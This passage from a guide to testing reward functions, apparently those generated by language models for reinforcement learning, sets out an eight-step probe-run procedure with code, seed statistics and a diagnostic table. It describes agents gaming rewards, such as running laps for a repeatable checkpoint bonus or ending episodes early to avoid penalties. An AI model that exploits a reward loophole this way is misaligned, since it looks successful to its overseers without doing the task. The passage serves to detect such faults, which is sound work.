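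Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that compares the average return in the two halves of a probe and warns if it falls by more than 10 per cent or changes by less than 5 per cent. The false alarms stopped, but performance hardly changed. On HalfCheetah, the average return was 2,040 with the old rule and 2,215 with the new one, and a single attempt without refinement reached 2,190. On Hopper, longer training helped more than changing the reward code. Refinement reached 525 with the old rule and 472 with the new one, while the simulator's default reward reached 882 when the agent trained for as many episodes as refinement with the old rule had used in total.

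The new rule also can't detect reward hacking, because it is based only on the return, which rises steadily when an agent gets better at exploiting a fault. Locomotion still needs a separate task score, such as the distance covered before a fall.

### A procedure for probe runs

A probe run shows which behaviour an agent learns first under a reward function. The run should come after the static and unit tests, because they can catch simple errors, such as a misspelt field name, with less computation.

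1. **Log the task score apart from the shaped reward.** The task score should come from the simulator or a separate program, never from the reward code. If one number can't cover the task, log several, such as parcels shelved, parcels cracked and peak contact force. Also record how each episode ended and how long it lasted.

2. **Compare failed episodes with a known good run.** This works at any reward scale, unlike a fixed threshold of 0.5. The good run can be a hand-built one from the unit tests, and both returns should use the same discount factor.

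```python
def probe_report(episodes, good_return):
    # good_return: return of a known good run under the same reward code
    n = len(episodes)
    success = sum(e.success for e in episodes) / n
    suspicious = sum(not e.success and e.ret > good_return
                     for e in episodes) / n
    parts = {k: sum(e.parts[k] for e in episodes) / n
             for k in episodes[0].parts}
    return success, suspicious, parts
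```

In the gridworld with the repeatable checkpoint bonus, an agent that spends the episode running laps gets a return of 25, while one that takes the direct route gets 10, so the laps count as suspicious. An agent that has passed the checkpoint once but hasn't yet found the goal has a return of 1, which doesn't count as suspicious.

3. **Log each component of the reward.** The reward function should return its terms separately, as Eureka requires, and the report should give their totals per episode. A step reward of 0.02 attracts no attention until its total exceeds the completion bonus. A component that is 0 in every episode may have a condition that the agent never meets, or one that the code misspells.

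4. **Vary the seeds and retest the winner.** For four tasks, Wang and colleagues trained every combination of five generated programs and five seeds. On DoorKey-8×8, differences between programs accounted for an estimated 96 per cent of the variation in results, and on Hopper for only 7 per cent. Extra candidates are thus more useful in the first task and extra seeds in the second, although the estimates are rough. A few seeds can expose a gross fault but can't rank similar programs. If results have a standard deviation of 40 points, as on KeyCorridor, detecting a difference of 30 points with 80 per cent reliability takes about 28 seeds per program. Selection adds a bias of its own. Among 16 equally good programs whose measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best will look about 18 points better than it is, so its score should come from new seeds.

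5. **Watch trajectories.** Choose the failed episodes with the highest returns, a few random ones, and some from the point in training where the shaped reward peaked. The last group comes closest to what the reward function favours. Read the logged forces and speeds alongside the video.

6. **Interpret the curves together.** The same rise in shaped reward can have several causes.

| Success rate | Shaped reward | Further sign | Likely cause |
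|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | No suspicious episodes | The reward works so far |
| Stays low | Rises | Failed runs earn more than a good run | Specification error |
| Stays low | Rises | More subgoals reached, no suspicious episodes | The agent has learned part of the task |
| Stays low | Rises | Episodes get shorter | The agent quits to avoid penalties |
| Stays low | Stays flat | Components hardly change | Weak shaping or too little training |
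| Rises, then falls | Rises | Failed runs overtake successful ones | The agent has found a loophole |

7. **Decide when to stop.** End a probe early if suspicious episodes become common in several seeds, because more training will only strengthen the behaviour. If success stays low without suspicious episodes, extend the probe before changing the code. On KeyCorridor, 800-episode probes led to 100 per cent success and 500-episode probes to 40 per cent, though with only three seeds each. Repeated revision can do harm, as when a third round with CARD considerably lowered performance on two tasks. If three revisions haven't fixed the problem, work out the returns by hand before asking for a fourth.

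8. **Keep the same logs in the full run.** Some faults appear only after a probe would have ended. In the experiment by Helff and colleagues, the reward and the stricter test score separated only after about step 250 of 500. An automatic alarm for suspicious episodes can pause the full run at that point, and the last checkpoint before the alarm is a sensible place to resume once someone has corrected the reward. A change of learning algorithm calls for a new probe, since a reward function that suits one algorithm may fail with another.
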